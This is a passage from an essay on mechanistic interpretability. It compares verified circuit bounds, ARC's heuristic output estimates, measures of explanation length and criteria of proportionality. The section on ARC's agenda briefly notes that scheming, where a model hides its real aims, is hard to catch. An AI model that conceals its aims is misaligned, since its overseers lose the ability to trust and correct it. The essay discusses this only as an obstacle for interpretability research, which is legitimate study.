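The bounds for the whole model are still vacuous, meaning too weak to rule anything out. The study gets non-vacuous bounds for single MLP layers, but it does not fully cover attention or the layers that rescale activations. For now, the interaction term is more useful for finding the neurons where a list of separate features is not enough. Gross suggested in the AXRP interview that a proof could then cover features in threes or fours at only those neurons, which would make it longer.

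### Certificates near particular inputs

Another way to get guarantees for larger networks is to cover fewer inputs. Formal verifiers for neural networks calculate limits on the output that hold throughout a small region of inputs. Researchers have mostly used them to check that a small disturbance to the input cannot change a network's answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses them to check circuits, parts of a network that supposedly account for some behaviour.

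They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network. The verifier then tries to prove that

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every z within a set distance of some chosen inputs. Outside the circuit, the copy's activations stay fixed. A second kind of certificate lets those activations take any values that the full network can produce in the region. This resembles a pessimal ablation, but with a narrower range of values for the verifier to worry about. In tests on vision models, tiny changes to the input were enough to break the match for circuits that standard methods had found by sampling.

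Hadad and colleagues also want circuits to be as small as possible, which can be defined in several ways. In a version of their toy example, a network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂. One component outputs x₂, two others each output x₁, and the network combines all three outputs with exclusive-or, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the answer is x₂. Removing any single component can change the answer, but removing both copies of x₁ always leaves it correct. A search that tries removing one component at a time could therefore stop at a circuit three times as large as necessary.

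Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification to the SAEs and transcoders that stand in for parts of language models. They first rephrased sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For GPT-2's SAEs, replacing one word with a synonym kept roughly 11 of the 20 on average, and paraphrasing the full sentence kept about 5. Most of the other SAEs and transcoders they tried were more stable. Some of the instability comes from the language model itself, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the single-synonym versions.

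The guarantee covers a region around a sentence that includes the activations its synonym versions produce at a given layer. The goal is to find the smallest δ such that no number in the SAE's reconstruction can be wrong by more than δ anywhere in the region. The verifier gives an upper limit on this worst error, and a deliberate search for bad cases gives a lower one. In GPT-2, both limits rise in the later layers. A loose proof would raise only the upper limit, so the rise in both shows that the SAEs themselves are less faithful in those layers.

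Training an SAE with the verifier's bound as part of its objective cut that bound by about 90 per cent at layer 6 and the number of active features by 81 per cent, to about 14. But only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the region.

These certificates cover infinitely many points, but only near chosen inputs. They bound how much an explanation can disagree with the network, but do not show whether the network's answers are right. Verifying a thousand sentences would give no bound on accuracy over English text. Ladner and Althoff's guarantees also apply to only one layer at a time, because their verifier does not yet scale to following a region through the whole model.

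### Estimates in place of bounds

Researchers who want to cover every input and avoid worst-case assumptions can give up proof. In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic arguments, which produce a best estimate instead of a bound. The estimate starts from the assumption that quantities are unrelated and is revised when someone points out a connection.

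Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, x and y, and applies ReLU. Each input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If they are independent, the neuron's average output is about 0.56. If y always equals x, it is about 0.80, and if y always equals −x, it is 0. Without information about how the inputs are related, a proof can only show that the average is between 0 and 0.80. A heuristic argument that assumes independence gives 0.56. If someone then notices that an earlier part of the network makes y equal −x, the estimate becomes 0.

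The difference is much larger with many small errors. If 10,000 errors could each be 0.01 in either direction, their sum could be as large as 100, but it will typically be about 1 if they are independent. The estimate of 1 is far more informative than the limit of 100, but it is wrong if the errors line up, and we couldn't tell from the calculation whether they had.

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that has since worked on making such estimates for neural networks. In 2025, ARC set itself the goal of doing better than random sampling. *Competing with sampling* explains this goal using an imagined catastrophe that occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random samples to observe it. Someone who knows about the three conditions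 can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million samples in all.

ARC conjectures that an estimator of this kind can always at least match sampling. For any network, there should be an explanation, no longer than some fixed multiple of the network's own length, that lets an estimator achieve

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. This is the accuracy that 1/ε² random samples would give. An explanation could cheat by stating the average output, so ARC actually requires accurate estimates, on average, for questions chosen at random after the explanation is fixed.

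The estimator must also base its estimate on the network's structure, a condition that ARC has not fully formalised. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but ARC's estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because no structural reason has been found to expect the same result on the other inputs.

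ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as long and as opaque as the network. The conjecture limits their length but includes no preference for shorter ones. ARC's earlier idea, surprise accounting, penalises length. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour once we know the explanation, both measured in bits. This sum resembles the length of a two-part code.

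The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate such a network's average output without running it on any inputs. They start with the input distribution and approximate how each layer changes it. The simplest versions track the means and covariances of the activations. More accurate versions add higher-order cumulants, which describe how the distribution departs from a normal one.

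For a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with the network's width. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small ε. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. It did especially well at estimating the probability of rare events.

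The guarantee covers the average error over random choices of weights, so it does not certify the estimate for any particular network. Training also makes weights depend on one another in ways that make a presumption of independence risky. ARC reports progress on trained two-layer networks, but trained language models are much harder. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* argues that rare behaviour such as scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, poses a further difficulty. A search for explanations would have to account for this behaviour, though it contributes nothing to the model's performance, without wasting effort on countless other details that also contribute nothing.

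Unlike a proven bound, a heuristic estimate of accuracy can be too high as well as too low, so an estimate of 99 per cent might reflect a good explanation or a missed correlation. In the AXRP interview, Gross favours using proofs for the structured parts of a network and heuristic arguments or sampling for the noise. The result would still be an estimate, but the presumption of independence would apply only to the parts where nobody had found structure.

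## What counts as the length of an explanation

Researchers have used at least seven quantities as the length of an explanation, or as a stand-in for it. For example, ARC's surprise accounting measures explanations in bits, while Gross and colleagues measure proofs in operations. The quantities have different units, and each leaves something out of the count.

| Quantity | Used or proposed by | Counted | Free |
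|---|---|---|---|
| Bits to transmit activations | Ayonrinde and colleagues | Every feature's value on every token | The dictionary, labels for its features, training |
| Bits to state weights and wiring | Gauderis and colleagues | The contents of the parts and the connections between them | Relating the parts to human concepts, finding the decomposition |
| Operations to run a verifier | Gross and colleagues | Additions, multiplications and so on for a network of a given size | The general argument Q, finding the proof |
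| Asymptotic complexity | Gross and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | How fast the operations grow with the network and its inputs | Constant factors, Q, finding the proof |
| Elapsed time | Wu and colleagues | Seconds on a particular computer | The length of the explanation given to the verifier, the argument that the bound is valid, finding the explanation |
| Unexplained dimensionality | Gross and colleagues | Numbers that the explanation leaves open | The explanation itself, all computation |
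| Human effort | Gauderis and colleagues, as interpretation complexity | Relating the parts to concepts a person already has | Finding the explanation |

None of these studies measures human effort, although it is arguably what the other six are meant to approximate.

### When a missing cost changes the ranking

Leaving out a cost does no harm if it is the same for every explanation, or too small to change their order.

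Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary, which adds fewer bits per token as the data grow. In their GPT-2 example, the dictionary takes 134 million bits, but each token takes 3,971 fewer bits than the raw activations would, so the SAE becomes shorter after about 34,000 tokens. Separating two similar SAEs takes far more data. If doubling the dictionary to 50,000 entries saved 10 bits per token, the savings would exceed the bits needed for the extra entries only after about 13 million tokens.

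The omission matters more for MNIST, which has only 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. If every number in the dictionary took 5 bits, each additional thousand features would add about 65 bits per image. Including the dictionary could therefore mean that the best SAE has fewer features. It could not favour the wide dictionaries of near-memorised digits, so it would not undermine the main result.

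Spreading the dictionary's bits over a billion tokens also assumes that the receiver wants all of them. A person who wants to understand one GPT-2 activation needs the dictionary entries for its 65 active features, which take about 349,000 bits, compared with 5,376 for the activation itself. That person also needs to know what the features mean. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, an explanation should be in natural language, but they treat the activations and directions as the explanation. Their bit count therefore does not depend on how much text it takes to describe each feature.

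Gross and colleagues leave out Q, the general argument behind their verifier, because they say the list of weights is much longer. That claim is doubtful for the small networks they studied. Each has 8,320 weights, which take up about 33 kilobytes at 32 bits per weight, roughly the size of a 5,500-word essay. The argument for the sub-cubic proofs takes many pages of definitions and theorems.

Even so, including Q would probably not change their main comparison. The cubic proof takes about 31 million more operations than the best sub-cubic one, so the sub-cubic Q would have to be longer than the cubic Q by a similar number of steps to reverse the order. Q could matter when two strategies have nearly equal operation counts, or when a network has so few possible inputs that brute force, which needs almost no supporting argument, takes only a few thousand steps.

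Wu and colleagues give their verifier a list that labels every neuron, but they measure only the verifier's running time. The bound must be valid whatever the list contains, but the list can be any length. Here it is short. If each of the 128 labels picks one of seven irreducible representations and one of 25 pairs of vectors, the labels take about 950 bits, whereas the network has about 46,000 weights. A rival explanation could reverse the ranking if it included a long table of facts about one particular network that a verifier could check quickly. It might take less time to verify but far more bits to state.

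None of the methods includes the computation needed to find the explanation. When a proof uses a matrix's singular values, for example, Gross and colleagues count only the operations needed to check the decomposition, not those needed to find it. The obvious search for the sub-cubic proofs' table of gaps takes longer than running the network on every input, so with that search, brute force would be the faster way to certify a single four-token network once. Gross and colleagues expect a faster search to be easy to write. For 20 tokens, the search time would hardly matter, because brute force is infeasible.

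It makes sense to exclude the work of finding an explanation when comparing finished explanations, just as the time it took to find an equation doesn't affect the equation's length. But someone deciding whether to interpret a network at all needs to include that work.

### One proof, three verdicts

The measures can rank proofs differently, as two of Gross and colleagues' proofs for the largest-of-four task show. The proof that uses a low-rank approximation of the attention matrix takes more operations than the basic sub-cubic proof (about 2^22 against 2^21) but leaves fewer dimensions unexplained (2^12 against 2^13). The two have the same asymptotic complexity, because the low-rank proof's extra term never dominates when the vocabulary is larger than the network's internal dimension, as it is here.

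Gross and colleagues round operation counts to the nearest power of two, so 2^21 could mean about 1.5 to 3.0 million and 2^22 about 3.0 to 5.9 million. The low-rank proof could therefore take anywhere from barely more operations to almost four times as many. For inputs of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, the rounded counts are equal, while the low-rank proof still leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained. The four-token case shows that the rankings can differ, but it is weak evidence that low-rank explanations generally take more work to check.

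Unexplained dimensionality can also fall without the explanation improving. It counts only the numbers inside a proof's black boxes, so structural assumptions, such as "this matrix has rank one", add nothing to it, however long they are. Under a literal reading of the definition, an assumption that listed every weight would leave no dimensions unexplained. The measure resembles a two-part code whose length includes the corrections but not the hypothesis.

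### Short descriptions that take a long time to use

An explanation that takes few bits to write down can take a long time to run, and vice versa. The instruction "run the network on all 16,777,216 inputs and count the right answers" is short, but carrying it out takes about 140 trillion operations. A lookup table of the network's answers takes up a lot of space but gives each answer almost immediately.

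The same problem affects descriptions of the weights. Gross and colleagues trained each network on random sequences generated from a seed. Anyone with the same software and hardware can therefore reproduce all 8,320 weights from the training program and its seeds, in less than an hour on one processor. The program and seeds may well be the shortest exact description of the network, but reading them doesn't reveal that the network attends to large tokens and copies them.

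A related problem is that in some formal systems, such as Martin-Löf type theory, a short proof can take a long calculation to check. Gross and colleagues therefore restrict their definition of proof length to systems in which checking time is proportional to length. For other systems, they would count the checking steps instead.

A description can even be short and fast to run but impossible to find in practice. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Suppose a generator turns a 100-bit seed into a million bits. Someone who knows the seed can describe the output by giving the generator and those 100 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer with realistic limits on computation who doesn't know the seed needs nearly a million bits. The proof assumes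 that secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.

### Why the language matters

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}.

U is a universal machine, which is in effect a general-purpose programming language. This looks like an objective measure of length, but it depends on U. The invariance theorem limits that dependence. For any two such languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

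|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The constant exists because a program in one language can run in the other if you put an interpreter before it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with Lisp and Python, and points out that even a large constant becomes irrelevant for long enough strings.

Explanations that people can understand are usually short enough that the theorem's constant, c, can matter when comparing their lengths. Suppose one explanation is g bits shorter than another in Python. Translation into Lisp could add up to c bits to the first and remove up to c from the second, so the theorem guarantees the same order only if g is more than 2c. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes a passage in which Kolmogorov expected lengths in reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of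 bits, not tens of thousands. In the earlier example of a unit with 64 possible inputs, the threshold rule was 41 bits shorter than the lookup table. Even if c were only 100 bits, the difference would have to be more than 200 bits for the theorem to guarantee that order.

An unreasonable language can give any result. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains that a chosen string can be made to look simple by modifying an ordinary language to reserve one very short program for that string. The new language can still compute everything the old one could.

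The theorem is even less useful for the codes that interpretability researchers use, because these are not universal languages. The difference in description length between two such codes can grow with the amount of data. When features A and B usually occurred together, coding them separately took 0.343 bits per token more than coding them jointly, or 343 million more bits over a billion tokens.

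Yang and colleagues consider a second language in which every rule is at most some constant factor longer than in the first. The standard guarantee about a rule's accuracy on new data from the same source then weakens by at most that factor. But the shortest rule that fits the data may differ between the two languages. With a factor of two, rules of 100 and 150 bits in the first language could be 200 and 150 bits in the second.

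In practice, a network's reported description length is the length of the shortest description someone has found, because no one can establish what the true shortest program is. Gregory Chaitin proved that any given formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

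### Choosing a measure in advance

A partial remedy is to choose the code before looking at the network, as in any two-part code, but this doesn't show that the code is good.

Researchers can also limit comparisons to one family of explanations, such as SAEs with the same architecture or networks under the same proof strategy. Any part of the length that all members share then cancels out. But such comparisons cannot show whether an SAE or a proof gives the better account of a network, and they can leave important choices open. When Bushnaq and colleagues considered grouping their weight subcomponents, the setting α still determined which ones to merge.

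A more ambitious approach is to use a code that gives short descriptions to whatever people find simple. *LT^2C^2* (2013) proposes a "language of thought" for short sequences, with a computable version of Kolmogorov complexity. Gauderis and colleagues' comonotonic code would do something similar for networks, if anyone could construct it. They suggest that researchers who don't believe simple components will be understandable can still adopt such a code in the hope that they will be, using a statistical device called a luckiness function. If the hope is wrong, the code wastes some bits but keeps its worst-case guarantees. However, those guarantees cover only the length of the message, not whether a person can understand it.

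The fourth approach limits the computation available to whoever uses the description. Finzi and colleagues apply the two-part code to a random source of data X, but consider only programs P that run within a time limit T. They choose the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure an observer can extract within the time limit, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

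A simple repeating pattern has low epiplexity because a tiny program can predict it. Random data also has low epiplexity, because no program can predict it better than one that treats every string as equally likely. Pseudorandom data gets almost the same scores as random data, which is the right result for an observer who can't find the seed. For real datasets, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simplest estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss.

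Gauderis and colleagues suggest epiplexity as an alternative to standard complexity measures, which assume unlimited computation and so model people poorly. It would need adapting. Finzi and colleagues designed it to compare datasets, where a high value is attractive because there is more to learn, but shorter explanations are normally better. Someone would also have to choose a time limit that represents a human reader. The definition still relies on a fixed universal machine, so epiplexity deals with excessive running time but not with the choice of language.

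### Simplicity among other virtues

A perfect measure of length would still capture only part of what makes an explanation good. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science, where a virtue is a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. Besides simplicity, these include accuracy on the data at hand, fruitfulness (success on new data), consistency, falsifiability, unification of separate observations, and appeal to general laws.

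Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation posits, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. L0 measures parsimony because it counts active features. They say that switching from L0 to description length solves several problems for SAEs, including unwanted feature splitting and the choice of dictionary width. This claim goes beyond the evidence so far, since the splitting result comes from a toy model and the main test of width used MNIST. They also say that finding an appropriate measure of simplicity is still an open question.

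Some of the other virtues involve length too. One is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes would spoil it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as a local maximum of

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation E gives to the data and k(E) is its complexity. With both terms in bits, this is the length of a two-part code with its sign reversed. The threshold rule for the 64-token unit passes: moving the threshold from 32 to 31 or 33 creates another exception and lengthens the message from 23.0 to 27.4 bits.

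But the lookup table also passes. Changing any entry makes the table wrong, and deleting one saves one bit but requires one bit to correct the error. No small edit improves the table, even though it is 41 bits longer than the threshold rule. To reject it, we have to compare it with a very different explanation, and then the choice of code matters again.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the method rewards accuracy and simplicity, and usually gives a useful bound only with a causal account of the network. Both have a stake in the methods they assess, since Ayonrinde co-wrote the description-length work on SAEs and Jaburi co-wrote the study of permutation networks. They also find that most interpretability methods neglect unification, because researchers usually explain one task or circuit at a time.

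Gross and colleagues' argument Q is valid for any weights, so they could write it once and use it for all 151 networks. Operation counts omit Q, which makes this unification harder to see, because the counts could have been the same if each network had needed its own argument. A measure that included Q and divided its length among the networks it covers would favour the more general explanation.

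## Whether length and fit together give a criterion of proportionality

Suppose researchers agree on how to encode explanations and how to measure their fit to a network. They might then hope to use length and fit together to find the right amount of detail, which is what philosophers want from proportionality.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Fit alone cannot determine how coarse an explanation should be, because the finest description always fits. Under the definition Geiger and colleagues use, translating a causal model one to one into new variables always gives an exact match. Leaving the variables unchanged is one such translation, so every network is a perfect abstraction of itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* adds that every model has a circuit with any chosen number of components, because a trivial circuit qualifies.

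*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfect fit can also be uninformative about the network. The paper examines a common test of whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with values from a second input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Single neurons rarely correspond to an algorithm's variables, so the researcher first uses an alignment map to convert the activations into new coordinates, swaps values there, and converts the result back.

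Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. The theorem has four other conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer can produce every output, given suitable activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

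Roughly, the activations still identify the input, so a complicated enough map can run the algorithm itself and then select activations that lead to the required answer.

In their experiments, the maps worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. A small network with random weights matched an algorithm for comparing pairs of objects on over 80 per cent of swaps. The researchers also tested whether language models could name the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. Models with 31 and 70 million weights never learned to do this, yet a nonlinear map could still align them with an algorithm for it. The fit was perfect at every model size when the weights were random.

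The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with new names, it failed. This suggests the map had memorised facts about particular names, and that testing on new inputs can expose some spurious alignments.

Measuring length could reveal others. An eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with a 410-million-weight model almost perfectly at every stage of training. One- and two-layer maps did so only later in training, and linear maps came close only once training had finished. Counting the map's length would therefore give the trained model a better score than the randomly initialised one. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

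Some researchers avoid having to balance length against fit by restricting the map. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map in advance by keeping some of the network's own activations unchanged. Allowing only linear maps is a weaker restriction. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even these can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for, so a short map can still be spurious. In one case, a map somewhat more flexible than a linear one made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

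### Two forms of the criterion

There are two obvious ways to combine length with fit. One is to set a tolerance ε, as in rate-distortion theory, and look for the smallest length L(H) that keeps the distortion D(H) within it. The other is to set a price λ for each unit of distortion and

minimise L(H) + λD(H).

L(H) has to include the bits needed to describe any alignment map. Specifying a rotation of 16 activations takes 120 numbers, or 960 bits at 8 bits each, which is far more than a circuit with three gates needs.

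The unit with 64 possible inputs shows how the two forms behave. It fires on tokens from 32 upwards, except that it also fires on token 7 and does not fire on token 50. Let D be the number of tokens the explanation gets wrong.

| Explanation | Bits | Wrong tokens | Tolerances that select it | Values of λ that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and both exceptions | 23.0 | 0 | 0 | Above 8.5 |
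| Threshold and one exception | 18.0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Threshold alone | 6.0 | 2 | 2 to 31 | 0.17 to 8.5 |
| Always fires | 1.0 | 32 | 32 or more | Below 0.17 |

The choice of error tolerance or of λ determines how coarse the explanation is. Nothing about the unit rules out "always fires" for someone who accepts 32 errors. The tolerance and λ forms also differ slightly, because no value of λ selects the message with one exception. Correcting the first error adds 12 bits and correcting the second adds only 5, so any λ that justifies the first correction also justifies the second.

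Zero tolerance is unrealistic for many large models. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that, up to small terms,

bits the AI fails to predict + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the right output given the input.

The first and last quantities are averages, and complexity means Kolmogorov complexity. If an AI performs well on a complicated task, it leaves few bits unpredicted, so a completely faithful explanation of the AI must be long. For example, if the right outputs have an average complexity of 1,000 bits and the AI fails to predict 200 of them, the explanation must be at least about 800 bits long. That is only about 100 characters of text, so the inequality rules out readable explanations only when outputs are far more complex than this. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter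 for the application, so someone must decide which parts those are.

### Where the exchange rate comes from

A two-part code measures length and error in bits, which might seem to settle λ at 1. But the corrections grow with the number of observations, n, while the hypothesis grows much more slowly. The rule therefore amounts to minimising

L(H) + n × (bits lost per observation),

and n does the work of λ.

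Suppose Sophie the pigeon pecks at 70 per cent of scarlet targets and 69 per cent of crimson ones, and sees both equally often. Ignoring the shade adds about 0.000085 bits per target to the description of her responses. Giving each shade its own probability lengthens the hypothesis by about ½ log₂ n bits for n targets, on a standard approximation, so distinguishing the shades shortens the total description only after nearly 100,000 targets. If the rates were 50 and 80 per cent, ignoring the shade would add 0.073 bits per target, and distinguishing the shades would shorten the total after about 35.

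If Sophie pecked at both shades equally often, separating them would never shorten the total description. But given enough data, a two-part code separates any shades whose effects differ at all, which is the same strict rule as in causal feature learning.

In an experiment on a pigeon, n is the number of trials someone ran. A researcher studying a network can generate as many inputs as the available compute allows, and nothing about the network determines how many to use. Spreading the description length of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary over a billion tokens favours finer dictionaries than spreading it over a million. Bits give length and error a common unit, but the researcher still decides how much error counts relative to length by choosing n.

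Compact proofs don't even have a common unit for length and fit, because length is measured in operations and fit in accuracy. One proof clearly ranks above another only when it is both shorter and tighter. For example, Gross and colleagues' best sub-cubic proof is both shorter and tighter than the one with a low-rank attention matrix. The cubic proof is longer than the best sub-cubic one but gives a tighter bound (0.953 against 0.702), so neither ranks above the other. No proof ranks above the empty proof either, since none is shorter.

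Setting a tolerance for fit avoids the need for a common unit to weigh it against length. Among the published proofs, someone who needs to prove an average accuracy of at least 70 per cent should use the sub-cubic proof, and someone who needs 90 per cent should use the cubic one. Only the brute-force proof can establish 99 per cent.

Deciding how much extra length to accept for a better fit is less arbitrary than it looks, because when one explanation captures most of the regularity, people can disagree a good deal about the exchange rate and still choose the same explanation. Moving from the sub-cubic to the cubic proof takes about 1.3 million operations per percentage point of accuracy, and moving from the cubic proof to brute force takes about 30 trillion. The cubic proof is therefore the best of the four at any exchange rate between those two figures. The bare threshold for the 64-token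 unit is also best over a wide range, with the highest suitable λ about 50 times the lowest.

### A coarse variable with a long definition

Penalising length gives us coarser explanations only if coarser explanations are shorter. Suppose a different unit fires for an arbitrary half of the 64 tokens. A variable with two values, "in the half" and "not in the half", is as coarse as a non-constant variable can be, but defining it takes 60.7 bits.

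Another variable divides the tokens into eight contiguous bands, each with an output of "fires" or "does not fire". Choosing seven boundaries from the 63 possible places takes log₂ C(63, 7), or 29.0 bits, and the outputs take 8 more. The complete message takes 37 bits, even though this variable has eight values instead of two.

Neither variable is a coarsening of the other in Kinney and Lombrozo's sense, because the bands cut across the arbitrary half. Kinney and Lombrozo avoid a more general measure of compression. Entropy would make a variable's compression depend on how often its values occur, and they see no reason why it should. Counting values would fail for some variables with infinitely many values.

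The problem also arises when one variable is a coarsening of the other. The token's identity has 64 values, and the sender and receiver already share the numbering, so the variable needs no definition. The sender uses 64 bits for a table of outputs. With the two-valued variable, the definition takes 60.7 bits, and the sender needs one more bit to specify which half fires. Coarsening moves nearly all the bits from the table into the definition and saves about two.

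For this unit, "in the half" corresponds one to one with firing, so it is perfectly proportional and scores 0 on Gebharter and Eronen's V, while the token's identity scores 0.83. Their description lengths barely differ. Renumbering the tokens so that the half became tokens 32 to 63 would shorten the coarse message to about 6 bits, but V would stay the same because the causal facts would be the same.

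### A loose bound from a good explanation

A proof's tightness is also an unreliable measure of how much causal information an explanation preserves. Gross and colleagues replaced the direct path, the contribution that skips the attention head, with a low-rank approximation. One way of limiting the resulting error gave an accuracy bound of 0.633. Another, using only singular values, gave 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The two proofs take about the same number of operations and, after rounding, leave the same number of dimensions unexplained.

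The approximation discards the same information in both cases, so nearly all of the difference is proof slack. The direct path has little effect on the network's answers, but treating tightness as a measure of lost detail would imply that the path needs a much finer description.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because brute force gives a perfectly tight bound without any explanation. Tightness measures whether we can prove that the answers are right. Comparing the explanation with the network under interventions would better measure the lost causal detail. This comparison would not provide a guarantee, but a clumsy proof would not distort it.

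### How the two methods do on the philosophers' tests

Neither method automatically rejects irrelevant detail. In a language with a short word for red, a message that treats scarlet and crimson separately is needlessly long. But if the language has words only for particular shades, the sender has to define red by listing them, which saves little or nothing. Similarly, a verifier must be valid whatever the network does, so it can treat two inputs as one case only if it can check with little computation that the network treats them alike. Gross and colleagues could merge tokens well below the maximum because attention rises steadily with token size, so those tokens receive very little. Without such a regularity, the verifier would have to check each token, and merging them would save no computation.

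Both methods penalise the loss of relevant detail. A two-part code does this roughly as the philosophers' test requires, because merging shades with very different effects needs more correction than merging those with similar effects. A proof can certify for a whole group only what holds for its worst member. In the 64-token example, a verifier that treated tokens 32 to 63 as one group could not certify that the unit fires for any of them, because the unit doesn't fire for token 50. That one exception would count as 32 errors unless the proof handled token 50 separately.

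Description length deals quite well with Franklin-Hall's long lists. Suppose the data record 1,000 occasions, including whether anyone tickled Sophie, and it takes 10 bits to name a cause from a list of 1,024. Identifying one unexplained peck among the 1,000 occasions also takes about 10 bits, so adding tickling to the explanation starts to shorten the total description when it accounts for a second peck. If nobody tickled her, mentioning it adds 10 bits without explaining any pecks. The data determine which alternatives matter, so someone still has to decide which situations the data should cover. Compact proofs exclude empty explanations only if we require a minimum bound, because the empty proof takes no computation.

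Two-part codes work well for probabilistic causes, provided someone chooses n. For compact proofs, this test is mostly hypothetical. Gross and colleagues expect their method to extend from accuracy to cross-entropy loss with little extra work. But Wu and colleagues' proofs for permutation networks gave no meaningful bound on loss, so it isn't clear that proofs relying on worst-case assumptions could capture small differences in probability.

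### A real criterion, another virtue or a matter of purpose

The strongest argument that length and fit give a real criterion is based on prediction. Geiger and colleagues argue that we usually want an explanation to cover more than the behaviour we have already observed. If a child uses a general algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too. They also cite evidence that both people and neural networks learn in ways consistent with compression. A researcher could therefore choose the exchange rate between length and fit that gives the best predictions on new inputs, without considering anyone's interests.

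That would help to reject the alignment maps that memorised names. But it can't show that the full list of weights is too detailed, because the weights predict the network's behaviour perfectly on every new input. The usual statistical reason for preferring a simpler hypothesis is that detail fitted to a sample can make predictions on new cases worse. This reason doesn't apply to the weights, because they aren't a guess about the network based on a sample.

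The case for treating length as a different virtue from proportionality is that we use the two to make different choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as a sign of truth, which is relevant when two algorithms compete to explain the same network. But when we choose how much detail an explanation should include, the coarse and fine descriptions may both be true. "The target was red" and "the target was scarlet" are both true of Sophie's target, and we want to know which detail made a difference to her pecking.

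Woodward's reply to *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* supports this separation. In the pigeon example, he assumes that redness is no harder or easier to cite than scarlet. In his thin-gas example, leaving out the molecules loses practically no relevant information, so there is no need to weigh information against brevity. On this view, proportionality concerns which differences matter to the effect, while description length concerns how hard those differences are to state. The two diverge for the unit that fires for an arbitrary half of the tokens, because membership in that half matters to its firing but is hard to state.

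This argument is persuasive about length alone but less so about length and fit together, because most real cases involve some loss, and someone has to decide how much to accept. Woodward agrees that such trade-offs are common. He distinguishes giving up detail for a claim that applies more widely from giving it up because information is hard to gather, remember or communicate. He doubts there is a single correct rate for these trade-offs, though he thinks it would be extremely interesting if people turned out to make them in much the same way.

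The purpose of an explanation can supply what the formulas lack. Gauderis and colleagues let the user set the tolerance and choose where to measure distortion. Measuring it on naturally occurring inputs tests whether the explanation matches what the network ordinarily does, and measuring it under interventions tests whether it gets the causes right. A purpose can also supply a common unit, which in the insurance example is money. With the smaller payout, knowing how much each applicant smokes is worth £5 more per applicant than knowing only who smokes, so the agent should ask the extra question if it costs £1. With the larger payout, the answer is worth nothing extra, so she shouldn't ask it.

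Of the three answers, this one fits the examples best. It accounts for the tolerance that both methods need, and it allows one explanation to be best for many purposes, as the cubic proof is across a huge range of ways of weighing length against fit. It also means the same level of detail can be right for one person and wrong for another. For example, "Fires from token 32 upwards" is detailed enough for someone who can accept two errors in 64, but not for someone who needs to know what the unit does with token 50.
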